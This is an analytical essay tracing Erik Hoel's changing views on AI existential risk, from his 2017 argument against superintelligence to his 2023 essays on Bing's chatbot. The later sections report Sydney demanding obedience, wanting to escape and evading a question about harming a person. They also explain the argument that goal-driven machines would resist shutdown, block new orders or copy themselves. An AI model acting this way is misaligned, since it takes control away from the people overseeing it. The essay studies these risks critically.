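# Erik Hoel's view of AI as an existential risk and how it developed

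## His 2017 argument that superintelligence is impossible, and why he gave it up

Erik Hoel is an American neuroscientist and novelist who has written about the dangers of artificial intelligence since 2017. In July of that year he argued that an AI far more intelligent than people could not exist, and that the thinkers who feared one had exaggerated the risk. In 2021 he called for a ban on human-like AI on moral grounds. In February 2023 he withdrew the 2017 argument and told the public that it was time to panic.

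Hoel took his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison under Giulio Tononi, working on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how fully a system's parts form a single whole. He later taught at Tufts University. In *Goodbye academia, hello Substack*, he announced that he was resigning his professorship there as his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, began to take paying subscribers. He describes himself as both an essayist and a scientist in *The Intrinsic Perspective is a newsletter about “consilience”*. His books include *The Revelations* (2021), a novel about young consciousness researchers, and the nonfiction book *The World Behind the World* (2023). More recently he founded Bicameral Labs, a nonprofit institute for consciousness research, which he introduced in *my new org to solve consciousness*.

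An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason across a very wide range of subjects, as a person can, though in Hoel's usage it may still be less capable than a person. A superintelligence is an AGI far more intelligent than any human. In 2021 Hoel used "strong AI" to mean general, human-like AI, as opposed to weak AI for particular tasks. Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want. Much of the early worry about AI risk came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and expected-value reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and from the rationalist community around the website LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

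### One scale or a tangled bank

Hoel's essay "Superintelligence is a free lunch" first appeared on a personal blog that no longer exists, and he later republished it in The Intrinsic Perspective. In it he argued against the runaway scenario, in which a machine slightly smarter than people builds a smarter one, and so on, until the machines are as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants. Hoel agreed that such a machine would be an existential threat if it could exist, because people could neither predict nor control it. But he disputed Elon Musk's 2014 guess that AI was probably the biggest existential threat. Hoel replied that nuclear war was a concrete danger that had nearly happened several times, whereas the danger from AI rested on many unproven assumptions. He thought anyone who wanted to rank AI among the top threats needed very strong arguments.

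Hoel was building on "The Myth of Superhuman AI", which the technology writer Kevin Kelly had published that spring. On his site The Technium, Kelly rejects the idea that evolution is a ladder with humans at the top, and prefers a chart in which species spread outward from the earliest life to form a disk. Kelly listed five objections to superintelligence, including that intelligence has many dimensions and that human minds are not general-purpose. Hoel thought most of them came from one disagreement about what intelligence is.

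In the view Hoel called "deistic", intelligence is a single quantity. Rocks have none, mice have a little, Einstein has a lot, and a god-like AI has far more. A diagram in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* shows a similar scale. Hoel added that calling the view deistic did not refute it. In the "evolutionary" view, which he favoured, intelligence is adaptation to a small subset of all possible problems. Different intelligences, such as an AI that flies planes and another that filters spam, then exist side by side like the plants and insects on the "tangled bank" at the end of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

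To give the single scale its due, Hoel looked for a definition that could make sense of it. IQ would not do, since nobody worries about a machine that merely scores well on a test for people. He turned to the measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in "Universal Intelligence", which scores an agent on every problem at once:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ

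Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning any computable setting in which the agent acts and collects rewards. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

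Hoel accepted that this makes superintelligence definable: it is whatever scores extremely high. He added that Einstein would score rather low, because most possible problems are things people are hopeless at, such as spotting the two pixels of matching colour on a noisy screen. (That step is shakier than it looks. The sum weights problems by simplicity, so a count of the problems people fail at does not settle their score.)

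Hoel's central argument was that a superintelligence could be defined but not built. He compared it to a "superorganism" fitter in every environment than the fittest creature now living there. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any microbe and hunt better than a pack of orcas. No such organism could exist, because a change that helps in one environment tends to hurt in others. Hoel held that minds face the same trade-offs, so no single brain or network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor huge numbers, tell a funny story and plan world domination.

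From this he predicted that a general intelligence that did fairly well at everything would lose to specialists that had given up breadth for skill. He thought this was already happening to human workers: "It's the generalists who are being replaced." His evidence was the well-known difficulty of getting a network trained on one task to perform another, and results from a talk he had seen by Julian Togelius, who builds game-playing AIs. Togelius had compared simple AI controllers across a range of fairly similar computer games, and none did well on all of them. These were reasonable observations about the AI of 2017, but they concerned small systems, most of which nobody had tried to make general.

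### What the theorem covers

The essay's title alludes to David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning or search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

A small example shows why. A hidden rule labels each of three inputs, A, B and C, "yes" or "no", so there are eight possible rules. A learner sees that A and B are both "yes" and must guess C. Only two rules fit, yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no. If all eight rules are equally likely, so are these two, and a learner that guesses "yes" again is right half the time, as is one that guesses the opposite or flips a coin. The same is true for any other labels of A and B, because a guess that is right under one rule is wrong under the rule that differs only on C.

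This result depends on giving every rule equal weight. Suppose instead that the world favours regularity, so that the two constant rules (all yes, all no) have a weight of 3/8 each and the other six have 1/24 each. After two yeses, the surviving rules have weights of 9/24 and 1/24, so "same again" is right nine times in ten and the contrarian once in ten. When the first two labels differ, which happens in one case out of six, both learners have even odds. Over all cases, the first learner is right five times in six and the second once in six. A learner that expects patterns therefore has an advantage in a world that contains them, though not in every conceivable world. The Legg-Hutter measure also gives simple environments more weight, so the no-free-lunch theorem gives no reason to think that all agents must score equally on it.

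Critics made this point most forcefully against François Chollet, a Google engineer who published a similar argument some months after Hoel. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought it a bad sign that anyone would cite it on the limits of AI. Yudkowsky replied at greater length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that some methods are more general than others in the sort of universe people live in, and his example is predicting the flips of a coin with unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, a predictor that follows Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads and no tails it gives tails one chance in six. It can learn that a coin lands heads 73% of the time, or 7%, without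 being told either. On a fair coin it does only slightly worse than always guessing 50-50. A person is more general still and will notice if heads and tails strictly alternate, a pattern Laplace's rule cannot represent.

Hoel had anticipated this objection. He wrote in the essay that the theorems hold over all possibilities, regardless of how likely each one is, and that he did not want to rely on the mathematics. He proposed a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that would apply across evolution, learning and engineering. This avoided the objection that defeated the formal version, but it left him with an analogy. Its strength depended on how steep the trade-offs in building minds are, which the theorems do not establish.

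### Replies, and a republished essay

A blogger whom a commenter addresses as Kaura took up this question in 2017 in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura agreed that no mind can be best at everything but argued that this is no comfort. An AI would be dangerous if it beat people at the problems that matter for predicting and changing the world, even if it were bad at matching pixels or throwing stones at mammoths, and Kaura saw no principle that rules out such an AI.

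Kaura then argued that the same trade-offs could favor machines, because evolved brains devote resources to many things a machine can do without. Neurons are noisy and need redundancy to compensate, and if they were much smaller they would start to misfire at random. Brains also have to run on scarce energy, shed heat and fit through a birth canal. Natural selection shaped human thinking for reproduction in social groups, where being likeable may help more than being right. An artificial system could trade the abilities that meet these demands for more useful ones.

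Hoel's original post had apparently also compared mental abilities to coupled sliders, citing savants as evidence that raising one lowers another. Kaura answered that in most people the abilities rise and fall together. As for the superorganism, Kaura argued that human civilisation comes close to being one, since people can clear a square kilometre of tardigrades and tardigrades cannot do the same to people. Kaura added that narrow AIs would not necessarily keep a general AI in check, because the general AI might be better than people at designing narrow ones.

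Kaura's reply is the stronger of the two on the question of danger. Hoel had shown, at most, that no intelligence can be best at everything, when he needed to show that none can be best at the things that matter. One of Kaura's commenters did find some use for the specialisation argument. If a mind has to be a complicated assembly of many parts, improvement should come piecemeal and across many systems, which makes a sudden leap by a single machine less likely. But this bears on how fast machines improve, not on whether they overtake people.

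Hoel republished the essay a few years later, most likely between the spring of 2021 and May 2022. The republished text cites a New Yorker article by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, which MetaFilter's *Story of Your Strife* (2021) linked to on 3 April 2021. The Club Troppo blog post *Why AI isn’t coming for us any time soon* quoted Hoel's essay at length on 27 May 2022. The earlier date is less certain, because Hoel updated the text from time to time and may have added the Chiang citation after republishing it.

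In a note at the end of the essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, he assessed how it had aged. He stood by his principle and still thought "true superintelligence" impossible. But he granted that single agents could now do well at several tasks without switching between separate modules, and that language systems had made massive progress. He now expected human-equivalent general AI within his lifetime, but doubted that it would have the "genie-like properties" that Bostrom and others imagined. The note is undated but must predate February 2023, when he disowned the reasoning he defends in it. If one agent can do many jobs well, his claim that generalists lose is weakened, and only his claim about an ultimate ceiling is unaffected.

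Readers disputed the ceiling Hoel had placed on intelligence. One pointed out, in the comments at The Intrinsic Perspective, that no theorem stops humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reader argued that there may be a frontier where getting better at some problems means getting worse at others, but that people could be far short of it. Hoel replied that he had never denied there were hills and valleys, only that there was a highest peak. He compared his critic to someone who straps a corkscrew to a sledgehammer and calls it a universal tool. The reader answered that a computer is already a general tool, because it can run a chess program even though none of its circuits was specific to chess beforehand.

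In the same exchange, Hoel distinguished superintelligence, which he took to mean something close to an omniscient genie, from merely superhuman intelligence, and ruled out only the first. A reader replied that a superhuman AI that worked around the clock, never aged and processed a million times more information than any group of people still sounded "worth taking as a serious threat". This counts against the essay's conclusion even if its premise is right, because if superhuman AI is a serious threat, the impossibility of superintelligence is little reason to call the risk overblown.

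Hoel made a fallback argument in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an undated companion essay. He supposed that someone had built an AI a hundred times smarter than people at every human problem, and said he would still not worry. Such an AI would lose to a weak chess player if it had only a king and pawns, and to a great human player of the strategy game StarCraft if it started thirty seconds late. Hoel argued that a lone machine against all of humanity would be in a worse position than in either game, and asked how it could conquer the world if it could not predict next week's weather. The argument works for a machine that starts with nothing and faces a united opponent. A reader doubted that the machine would start with nothing, since people might hand over one decision after another until they depended on AI as they now depend on electricity, which would leave humans unable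 to win.

### The retraction

Hoel gave up the no free lunch argument in *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, which he published in February 2023, days after Microsoft's new Bing chatbot alarmed its users. In the essay, he answers common reasons for dismissing AI risk, including his own. He noted that people usually trace the argument to Chollet, said he had made it several months before Chollet did, and wrote that he "was wrong."

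Hoel gave up the argument because its prediction failed. It implied that narrow AI would keep leaping ahead while anything resembling AGI lagged far behind, as he had expected in 2017. Instead, training networks to predict text had produced what he called "beta-AGIs", systems that could outperform people on many tasks, at least in speed and breadth. He thought ChatGPT was arguably more general than any living person, though unreliable and prone to banality. He was more worried by his conclusion that the space of possible general intelligences was probably large and easy to reach, since some of the first things researchers tried had led to general systems.

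The evidence supports the first half of this better than the second. Language models did refute the forecast that generality would be very hard to achieve. But one successful method is little evidence of how many others there are, and the breadth of a chatbot in 2023 could not show how far machines might surpass human intelligence. Hoel himself wrote that progress might stall with models more general than any human but not more intelligent. He credited events, not his critics, with changing his mind, although Kaura and the reader who used the lizard example had found the weak point in his argument before ChatGPT came out.

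The general models of 2026 write software, work on research mathematics and answer questions in almost any field. These abilities are very hard to reconcile with the claim that specialists must outcompete any broad intelligence. They do not refute the weaker claim that no system can be best at everything, but that claim does not imply that AI is safe.

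## The 2021 call to ban strong AI on moral grounds

On 30 June 2021, while he still doubted that superintelligence was possible, Hoel published "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI". In its subtitle, he proposed to ban AI research "by treating it like human-animal hybrids". The jihad comes from Frank Herbert's 1965 novel *Dune*. Herbert's glossary, reprinted in Sci Phi Journal, describes it as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". It took place long before the story begins and left a commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Herbert named the war after Samuel Butler. Plough's *Maniacal Visions* recounts that Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872) contains a long treatise on how machines may develop.

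Hoel wanted people to adopt the commandment against thinking machines from *Dune* without first fighting a war. One of his readers doubted that anyone would, since even in the novel people needed a catastrophe to persuade them.

### A taboo in place of a calculation

Hoel called for a ban on strong AI only. He told readers that nearly all existing systems were weak and that nobody would stop those. He did not yet count GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020, as strong, but he thought the best systems "may be getting close".

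Hoel objected partly because researchers would create a series of malformed minds, which he called "monsters", before they made one that worked. His far more important objection was that strong AI was wrong in itself. He thought it would be an abomination, "not an evolved being", and that its makers could do little with it except keep it as a slave.

Many people would forbid the creation of a half-human hybrid without first asking how much it might help medicine, and Hoel hoped they would come to feel the same way about a machine with a human-like mind. He did not think weighing benefits against harms could justify a ban, because there was, he wrote, "just as much an argument" for a utopia of great hospitals, automated farms and settled planets as for a superintelligence whose robots hunt people to death.

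But two stories can be equally easy to tell without being equally likely, and even equal odds may not make the calculation neutral. Another reader pointed out that the benefits of AI will still be available in a hundred or a thousand years. Suppose that strong AI built today has an even chance of ending in utopia or ruin, and that a century of further study would cut the chance of ruin to one in ten. Someone who reasons by expected value would then wait, unless the losses from the delay outweighed the 40-point reduction in risk. Hoel could therefore have made a cost-benefit case for a long pause, though he wanted a ban rather than a delay.

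The slavery charge is also incomplete, because it applies only if the machine is conscious. Hoel conceded that science has no accepted theory of consciousness, but he told a reader that there was a strong moral case whether or not AI was conscious. He thought a conscious AI was very unlikely to have the mind of a "warm fuzzy mammal" capable of love, and might be closer to an insect. However, the wrong involved depends on whether the machine can suffer. If it can, people might wrong it, and decent treatment might be a remedy, but otherwise nobody is enslaved and any harm must fall on people.

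Hoel's 2021 call for a ban did not depend on superintelligence or on a high estimate of the risk of extinction. An AI with only human ability, which he did expect, would already break the commandment, so he could consistently support a ban while thinking that Bostrom's scenario was impossible.

### Whether a ban could work

Under Hoel's proposal, a company that wanted to make an AI would have to show that the AI "can't pass certain general tests", is specialised in some fundamental way, and is not conscious as people are. The science-fiction writer Jetse de Vries replied that year in *A Proposal to ban AI research as “A Sound of Thunder”*. He noted that the only way to learn whether a system lacks an ability is to build it and test it. If the system passes, the company has already made the forbidden thing and must either destroy it or keep it. The forbidden abilities might also be inseparable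 from the ones the company wanted.

This objection is a bigger problem for Hoel's version of the ban than for others. A regulator worried about accidents can test a system in the laboratory and refuse to release it, but if creating the system is itself wrong, testing it afterward is too late. Later developments also support the second half of the objection, since the language models that followed GPT-3 are useful largely because they are general.

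De Vries pointed to a complication. The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai had proposed that AIs should be able to report on their own internal states so that people could ask them to explain their decisions. Such introspection is one of the main functions of consciousness, so a law that required AIs to explain themselves could push companies towards making them conscious, which Hoel's law would forbid.

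De Vries's argument from lives saved is weaker, because it relies on self-driving cars, and a car that only drives is weak AI, which Hoel did not want to ban. Road accidents killed about 1.35 million people in 2016, and de Vries estimated that self-driving cars would prevent at least a tenth of such deaths, or 135,000 a year. He also argued that a ban would prevent many happy future AIs from existing, and that people do not give up having children because some are born ill. When a reader raised a similar duty to artificial minds, Hoel asked how much anyone would owe a synthetic hive mind that did not care about its own members, and said he was not sure that sentience was good in itself.

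De Vries expected North Korea, Iran or Russia to ignore a treaty banning strong AI and use the chance to get ahead. In his answer to readers, Hoel relied on scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). He inferred that only very large technology companies could afford to build strong AI, and governments already regulate large companies. This argument addresses hobbyists and small laboratories but not states, which can buy computers. It also depends on a given level of ability staying expensive as chips and methods improve.

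Hoel's other ground for hope was arms control. He told a reader that nuclear arsenals had fallen from 30,000 warheads at their Cold War height to around 1,700 viable ones. Those figures fit only the United States, and they aren't directly comparable. The first is roughly the entire American stockpile at its peak in the 1960s, while the second is close to the number deployed and ready for use in 2021, when the whole stockpile was a little under 4,000. The world total was then about 13,000, down from some 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Arsenals shrank steeply by any of these measures, but only after several states had built nuclear weapons, which they still keep.

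His second example, the ban on biological weapons, is closer to what he wanted because it forbids possession outright. Hoel said that no major state had an active programme, though they easily could. The precedent is less reassuring than he suggested, since the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and then secretly ran a very large programme for years. A ban on strong AI would also be hard to verify, partly because software is easier to copy than germs are to grow.

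### Keeping the future human

Hoel made his case against unconscious machines in the spring of 2022, in *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future*. He argued that the most neglected goal for the long-term future was keeping humanity human. He accepted longtermism, the view that the interests of future people carry moral weight, and agreed that there could be so many future people that their interests matter enormously even when heavily discounted. But he wanted keeping humanity human to be a separate aim from avoiding existential risk, pursued alongside it. His rough measure was a "Shakespeare Test", based on whether the people of a future civilisation could still recognise themselves in Shakespeare's plays.

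Hoel thought three possible futures failed it. In the first, parents edit their children's genes for selfish advantages. In the second, linked brains merge into a single mind. In the third, the world is run by AIs that behave intelligently but experience nothing. He drew on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rulebooks so well that his written answers pass for a Chinese speaker's. Hoel cited a 2020 survey in which fewer than 18% of philosophers thought the room understands Chinese. He also noted that under integrated information theory, a computer simulation of a brain might not be conscious, even if it behaved exactly like the original.

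The main rival view is that anything that acts conscious is conscious. Hoel and Johannes Kleiner had published a mathematical argument that no experiment could test this view. A test needs a possible case in which a theory predicts a different experience from the one the subject's behaviour indicates, and a theory that equates the two allows no such case. Hoel concluded that very intelligent machines may well have no inner life. In his view, people would owe such machines nothing and should regard them as abominations, since they would replace consciousness with "a cold reptilian nothingness".

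The argument shows less than that. A theory that nobody can test may still be true, and Hoel granted in a note that AIs need not be Chinese Rooms, claiming only that they can be and perhaps will be. An unconscious machine also doesn't extinguish anything merely by existing, so the horror he described arises only if such machines replace people. On this side of the dilemma, his moral objection becomes a worry about human replacement, which is much closer to existential risk than his complaint about slavery was.

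Hoel's standard also contains a tension. He wrote that present-day ethics does not cover inhuman societies, yet he called three of them horrors. He could resolve this by judging only what people would lose and leaving aside the worth of whatever came after them.

The essay also records a change in his expectations. He described PaLM, a language model Google had announced the week before, as an artificial general intelligence that beat the average person on a set of cognitive tests, and warned that the future was coming faster than people thought. He withdrew the 2017 argument about ten months later.

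### Why he is not an effective altruist

These views put Hoel close to the effective altruists on AI, and readers often asked him where he stood. He answered in *Why I am not an effective altruist* (2022), written for a contest with a prize for the best criticism of the movement. He mentioned that an effective altruist organisation had once given him money.

Hoel attacked utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most total good, and called it a poison. Most people would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, but almost nobody approves of a surgeon who murders a stranger to supply five patients with organs, even though each act kills one person to save five. The philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" follows from the same kind of sum. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of one trillion, while two trillion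 people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each, have a total of two trillion, so the second world counts as better. Effective altruists, Hoel wrote, must either accept such results or dilute the theory with exceptions, as ancient astronomers added epicycles to preserve their Earth-centred model.

Hoel cited Yudkowsky as someone who accepts such conclusions. Yudkowsky tells readers to "shut up and multiply" and holds that enough hiccups would outweigh one person's death by shark attack. If a hiccup is bad by an amount h and the death by an amount S, then n hiccups are worse than the death once n is greater than S/h. Hoel denied that any such number exists. He argued that goods and evils are only partially ordered, which means that some pairs cannot be ranked against each other.

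His own case suggests otherwise. He imagined a worldwide vote in which everyone chooses to save the girl from the sharks and put up with the hiccups, so the voters firmly rank the two outcomes. They seem to hold that deaths come first and hiccups only break ties. This rule ranks every pair of outcomes, and under it no number of hiccups outweighs a death. But it also implies that even a one-in-a-billion risk of death should outweigh any amount of convenience, and people accept a risk of death for convenience whenever they drive to a shop.

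This supports the most damaging reply to Hoel's case, by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell in *Puzzles for Everyone*. Chappell argued that people mistake two general puzzles for problems of utilitarianism alone. Anyone who cares about future people has to say how to weigh their number against their quality of life, and anyone who acts under uncertainty has to say how to treat tiny chances of enormous outcomes. A rejoinder, *Puzzles for Some*, holds that these puzzles trouble only those drawn to very formal theories of morality, which is probably the position that suits Hoel best. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hoel answered that theories differ in how repugnant their results are and how easily one reaches them. He wrote that a theory of rights or duties may go wrong when an axe murderer is at the door, but it does not require anyone to keep maximising.

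He has a point about degree, but it counts against strict utilitarians, and an effective altruist need not be one. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this argument, without mentioning Hoel, in *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions*. Someone who rejects the movement's stranger ideas can still accept the simpler ones they rest on, such as giving a fixed share of income to the charities that do most good. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, likewise argues that everybody should share the movement's basic goals. Hoel partly agreed. He advised the movement to "dilute, dilute, dilute" and thought it was already doing so, which led one reader to complain that his remedy was the same as the practice he had condemned.

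Hoel repeated the criticism in September 2022 on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk, in the episode *Erik Hoel on Effective Altruism, Utilitarianism, and the Repugnant Conclusion*. Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Hoel's essay had used Bankman-Fried, a major funder of effective altruism, to illustrate treating morality as a market. The timing made the essay look prescient, though one donor's crimes are poor evidence about a moral theory.

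Hoel had few disagreements with either community about AI itself. In the essay he wrote that Yudkowsky had been "presciently correct" to sound the alarm early, and on the forum he listed AI safety among the causes he cared about and said that other philosophies could justify it. He disagreed with them about what would count as success. Reviewing the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* in *Book Review*, Hoel told the movement's leaders to stop entertaining the idea that the destruction of humanity would be bad only if the AIs that replaced it had the wrong values. When a reader of the 2021 essay wrote that even a successfully aligned AI would mean a final departure from the human, Hoel replied that this was "pretty much exactly how I feel".

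## The 2023 essays on Bing and the case for public alarm

In early February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited number of people access to a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On the evening of 14 February the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking to it. The chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney (Microsoft's internal name for it) and that it wanted to escape the search engine. It also told Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) took back the praise he had given the product a week earlier.

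Hoel sat up late reading screenshots of Bing's chatbot that other users had posted on Reddit. On 16 February he responded in The Intrinsic Perspective with *I am Bing, and I am evil*, whose title is one of the chatbot's own lines. In one screenshot the chatbot insisted on the wrong time of day and told the user, "You have to obey me, because I am your master." In another, a user asked whether it would permanently incapacitate a person if that were the only way to stop attacks on its instructions, and it declined to answer. Hoel concluded that Microsoft, in order to show off a demo, had released something it could not control.

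He attached two caveats. In a footnote he conceded that some of the screenshots might be hoaxes, that he could not verify them, and that Microsoft was probably changing the model so fast that nobody could reproduce the answers. He also wrote that Sydney lacked "the coherence and intelligence" to be a global threat. A week later, he replied to the objections he had met in "How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person", the essay in which he also withdrew his no free lunch argument.

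That second essay overstates one detail. Hoel wrote that Sydney had tried to break up Roose's marriage without any prompting, but *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) noted that Roose admitted trying to push the system out of its comfort zone. By March Hoel conceded that Roose had perhaps "leaned into it", though he still thought Sydney had started much of it.

People who already worried about AI drew weaker conclusions from the episode. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked whether these were the first signs of the risks he had written about, and answered "yes and no". He guessed that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story from its training data, and that Microsoft had used less of the training that makes chatbots polite. He expected the problem to be easy to fix, and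 thought the fix might give false reassurance. He was disturbed that nobody could explain the behaviour, and that companies were racing to build larger systems they understood no better.

*What Bing’s chatbot can tell us about AI risk*, from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation for people who want to do good, compares Bing to a video game shipped full of bugs. Its author thought there was a small chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, but expected companies to take more care as their products became more dangerous. Hoel expected the opposite. Microsoft had released Bing for the sake of a slightly better search bar, and he saw no reason to trust it with anything more dangerous. Both agreed that Microsoft had been hasty, and Bing is decent evidence of that. But the release of a harmless product cannot show how a company would treat one it believed could kill people.

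### The reasons for alarm

Hoel's first reason was that a neural network contains regions of behaviour that nobody has tested. His example was Loab, a sinister figure that users of an image generator had found the year before. When people fed pictures of Loab back in as prompts, the results became increasingly horrific. He feared that a future AGI might have a similar region and that somebody might reach it by accident with the wrong prompt.

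In an interview recorded on 6 March for Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk (2023), Hoel explained why such regions exist. He asked listeners to imagine alien neurosurgeons who want a child to pass a maths test. Instead of teaching the child maths, they scan the child's brain during the test, work out which connections led to wrong answers, rewire them and try again. Eventually the child does well even on new tests, but the aliens do not know how. Engineers train language models to predict text in roughly this way, so they know what they rewarded but not what else the network learned. For the same reason, Hoel was not reassured by the argument that "it's just autocomplete", since evolution selected people only for spreading their genes and they still went on to build atom bombs.

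Testing cannot cover every possible prompt. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces can receive about 10^47 different prompts of just ten pieces. But Sydney is a poor example of a hidden flaw. Mollman (2023) reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that a user in India had posted very similar replies on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022, though Fortune could not authenticate them. Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models. If the forum post was genuine, the company missed a warning, which supports Hoel's complaint about carelessness better than his point about undiscoverable behaviour.

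On the podcast he went further and said that most possible minds are insane, and that sane ones were hard for evolution to produce. He expected the same madness beneath the "butler mask" of almost every AI. This argument has the same weakness as his 2017 one, because it treats all possible minds as equally likely. Training, like evolution, does not pick minds at random, so the proportion of possible minds that are insane is weak evidence about the minds companies actually produce.

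A simpler worry is that an escaped "Sydney 5.0" could make a million copies of itself, so that "every individual AI is an army waiting to happen." Software does copy easily, but each copy needs a computer to run on. Hoel hoped AI could be contained because it was expensive, and put the cost of running ChatGPT at around $600,000 a day. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective answered that nearly all the expense lies in training, and that a finished model runs on ordinary servers. Spread over ten million daily users, $600,000 comes to six cents each. If running a copy is that cheap, Hoel's army is more plausible, and his hope of containing AI through its expense is weaker.

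Hoel then pointed out that about nine human species existed 300,000 years ago and only one survives. He wrote that *Homo sapiens* "almost certainly killed" the others and dismissed scholarly doubts as quibbling, but then allowed that the other species might have dwindled because *sapiens* hunted better. Researchers still argue over how much climate, small populations and interbreeding contributed. His conclusion depends only on the milder claim that a slight advantage is enough to displace a rival. Even so, the comparison with AI is more vivid than informative, because those species competed for the same food and territory and none of them had designed its competitor. Roberts said that Hoel's picture of Neanderthals welcoming *Homo sapiens* to their campfire made the hair on his neck stand up and opened him to the more analytical arguments.

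Hoel pictured the space of possible minds with all eight billion people as points almost on top of one another, whose differences look large only from close up. Because AI systems match human results by very different means, he inferred that engineers could create minds far from the human cluster, including much more intelligent ones. It is reasonable to infer that such distant minds are possible, but a mind can be very alien without being very intelligent. Neither the difference in methods nor ChatGPT's breadth shows how far machines can surpass people.

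His most technical reason was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival and power. Hoel traced the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A highly intelligent machine told to move a box across a room cannot finish if it loses power, so it has a reason to protect itself. It also cannot finish if its user gives it a different job. If there is a 10% chance of that, leaving the user in charge gives the machine a 90% chance of success. If it can block new orders without any downside, the chance rises to nearly 100%, so a machine whose only goal is to move the box will block them.

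Hoel called the resulting loss of control "inevitable", but the reasoning applies only to a particular kind of machine. If a machine's goal is to do whatever its user currently wants, a new order doesn't conflict with that goal. If resistance is likely to get it switched off, even the box may do better to obey. 80,000 Hours doubted that Bing had goals in the relevant sense, and its author added in a footnote that the notion of "having goals" is so vague that it casts doubt on the whole argument.

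In replies at The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel agreed that current models had no survival instinct and no good long-term goals, but he thought they could acquire both. He argued that insects pursue survival despite being much less intelligent than ChatGPT, so the instinct should be easier to build than the intelligence. This does not follow, because insects can also walk over rough ground, and engineers found that far harder to reproduce than playing chess. His stronger point was that a user can already give a model a motive, for instance by asking it to run a fantasy game, and the model will play the part until somebody overrides it.

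The comparison with wildlife is the best of Hoel's analogies, because it requires only indifference and a large difference in power. People build a car park over a meadow, and the animals never learn why. Hoel told Roberts that he had once called a rescue service for an injured rabbit outside his door, then gone home and eaten a pizza with pork on it. Economist Writing Every Day's *EconTalk Extra on Erik Hoel* (2025) presents the comparison as central to his case, with wild deer as the example. It doesn't explain how the machines would get the power, and unlike the animals, people are designing the machines and can refuse to give them that power. The comparison also describes a wider harm than extinction. Even if nothing went wrong, Hoel said, his children might grow up among entities that surpassed them at everything, including sympathetic conversation.

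### Danger without consciousness

Roberts wondered whether the Sydney transcript was frightening only because readers imagined feelings behind it. Hoel answered that feelings didn't matter, because he thought a system's intelligence was what made it dangerous. A film set can look like a town without having a hotel where anyone can spend the night, he argued, but anything that reliably acts intelligently is intelligent.

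He cited his own research to separate the two ideas. *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) analyses how scientists test a theory of consciousness. They use the theory to predict what a subject is experiencing from data about the subject's internal workings, such as a brain scan. They separately infer the experience from what the subject says or does. If the inferred experience is not among those predicted, either the theory or the inference is wrong.

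The substitution argument uses the gap between these two sources of data. For example, a theory might say that consciousness requires feedback loops. Network A has loops, and network B has none but gives exactly the same answers. When shown a red card, both report seeing red. An experimenter who trusts the reports must infer that both have the same experience, but the theory predicts that only A has one. Either the theory is wrong about B or B's report is misleading. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if internal data can always vary in this way while reports stay fixed, then either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. The other half of their dilemma is that no experiment can test a theory that equates experience with behaviour, a point Hoel had used in 2022.

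Critics have explored the proof's limits. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, argues that many swaps change only how a system encodes its states, not the functional relations between them. A theory based only on those relations makes the same prediction for both systems, so the proof doesn't apply to it. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) extends the dilemma to functionalist theories by substituting the shortest program that computes the same function.

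In the second Bing essay, Hoel wrote that he and Kleiner had "pretty much proved the orthogonality of consciousness from intelligence", meaning that either can vary without the other. The theorem is narrower than that, because it concerns whether scientists can test certain theories and does not establish that any two systems with the same behaviour differ in experience. When a reader asked how he could then call language models "probably not conscious", Hoel replied that the proof covered only theories that map physical states to experiences, and that stranger kinds of theory might exist. His point about safety holds without the theorem, because a system that can plan and carry out an attack is dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

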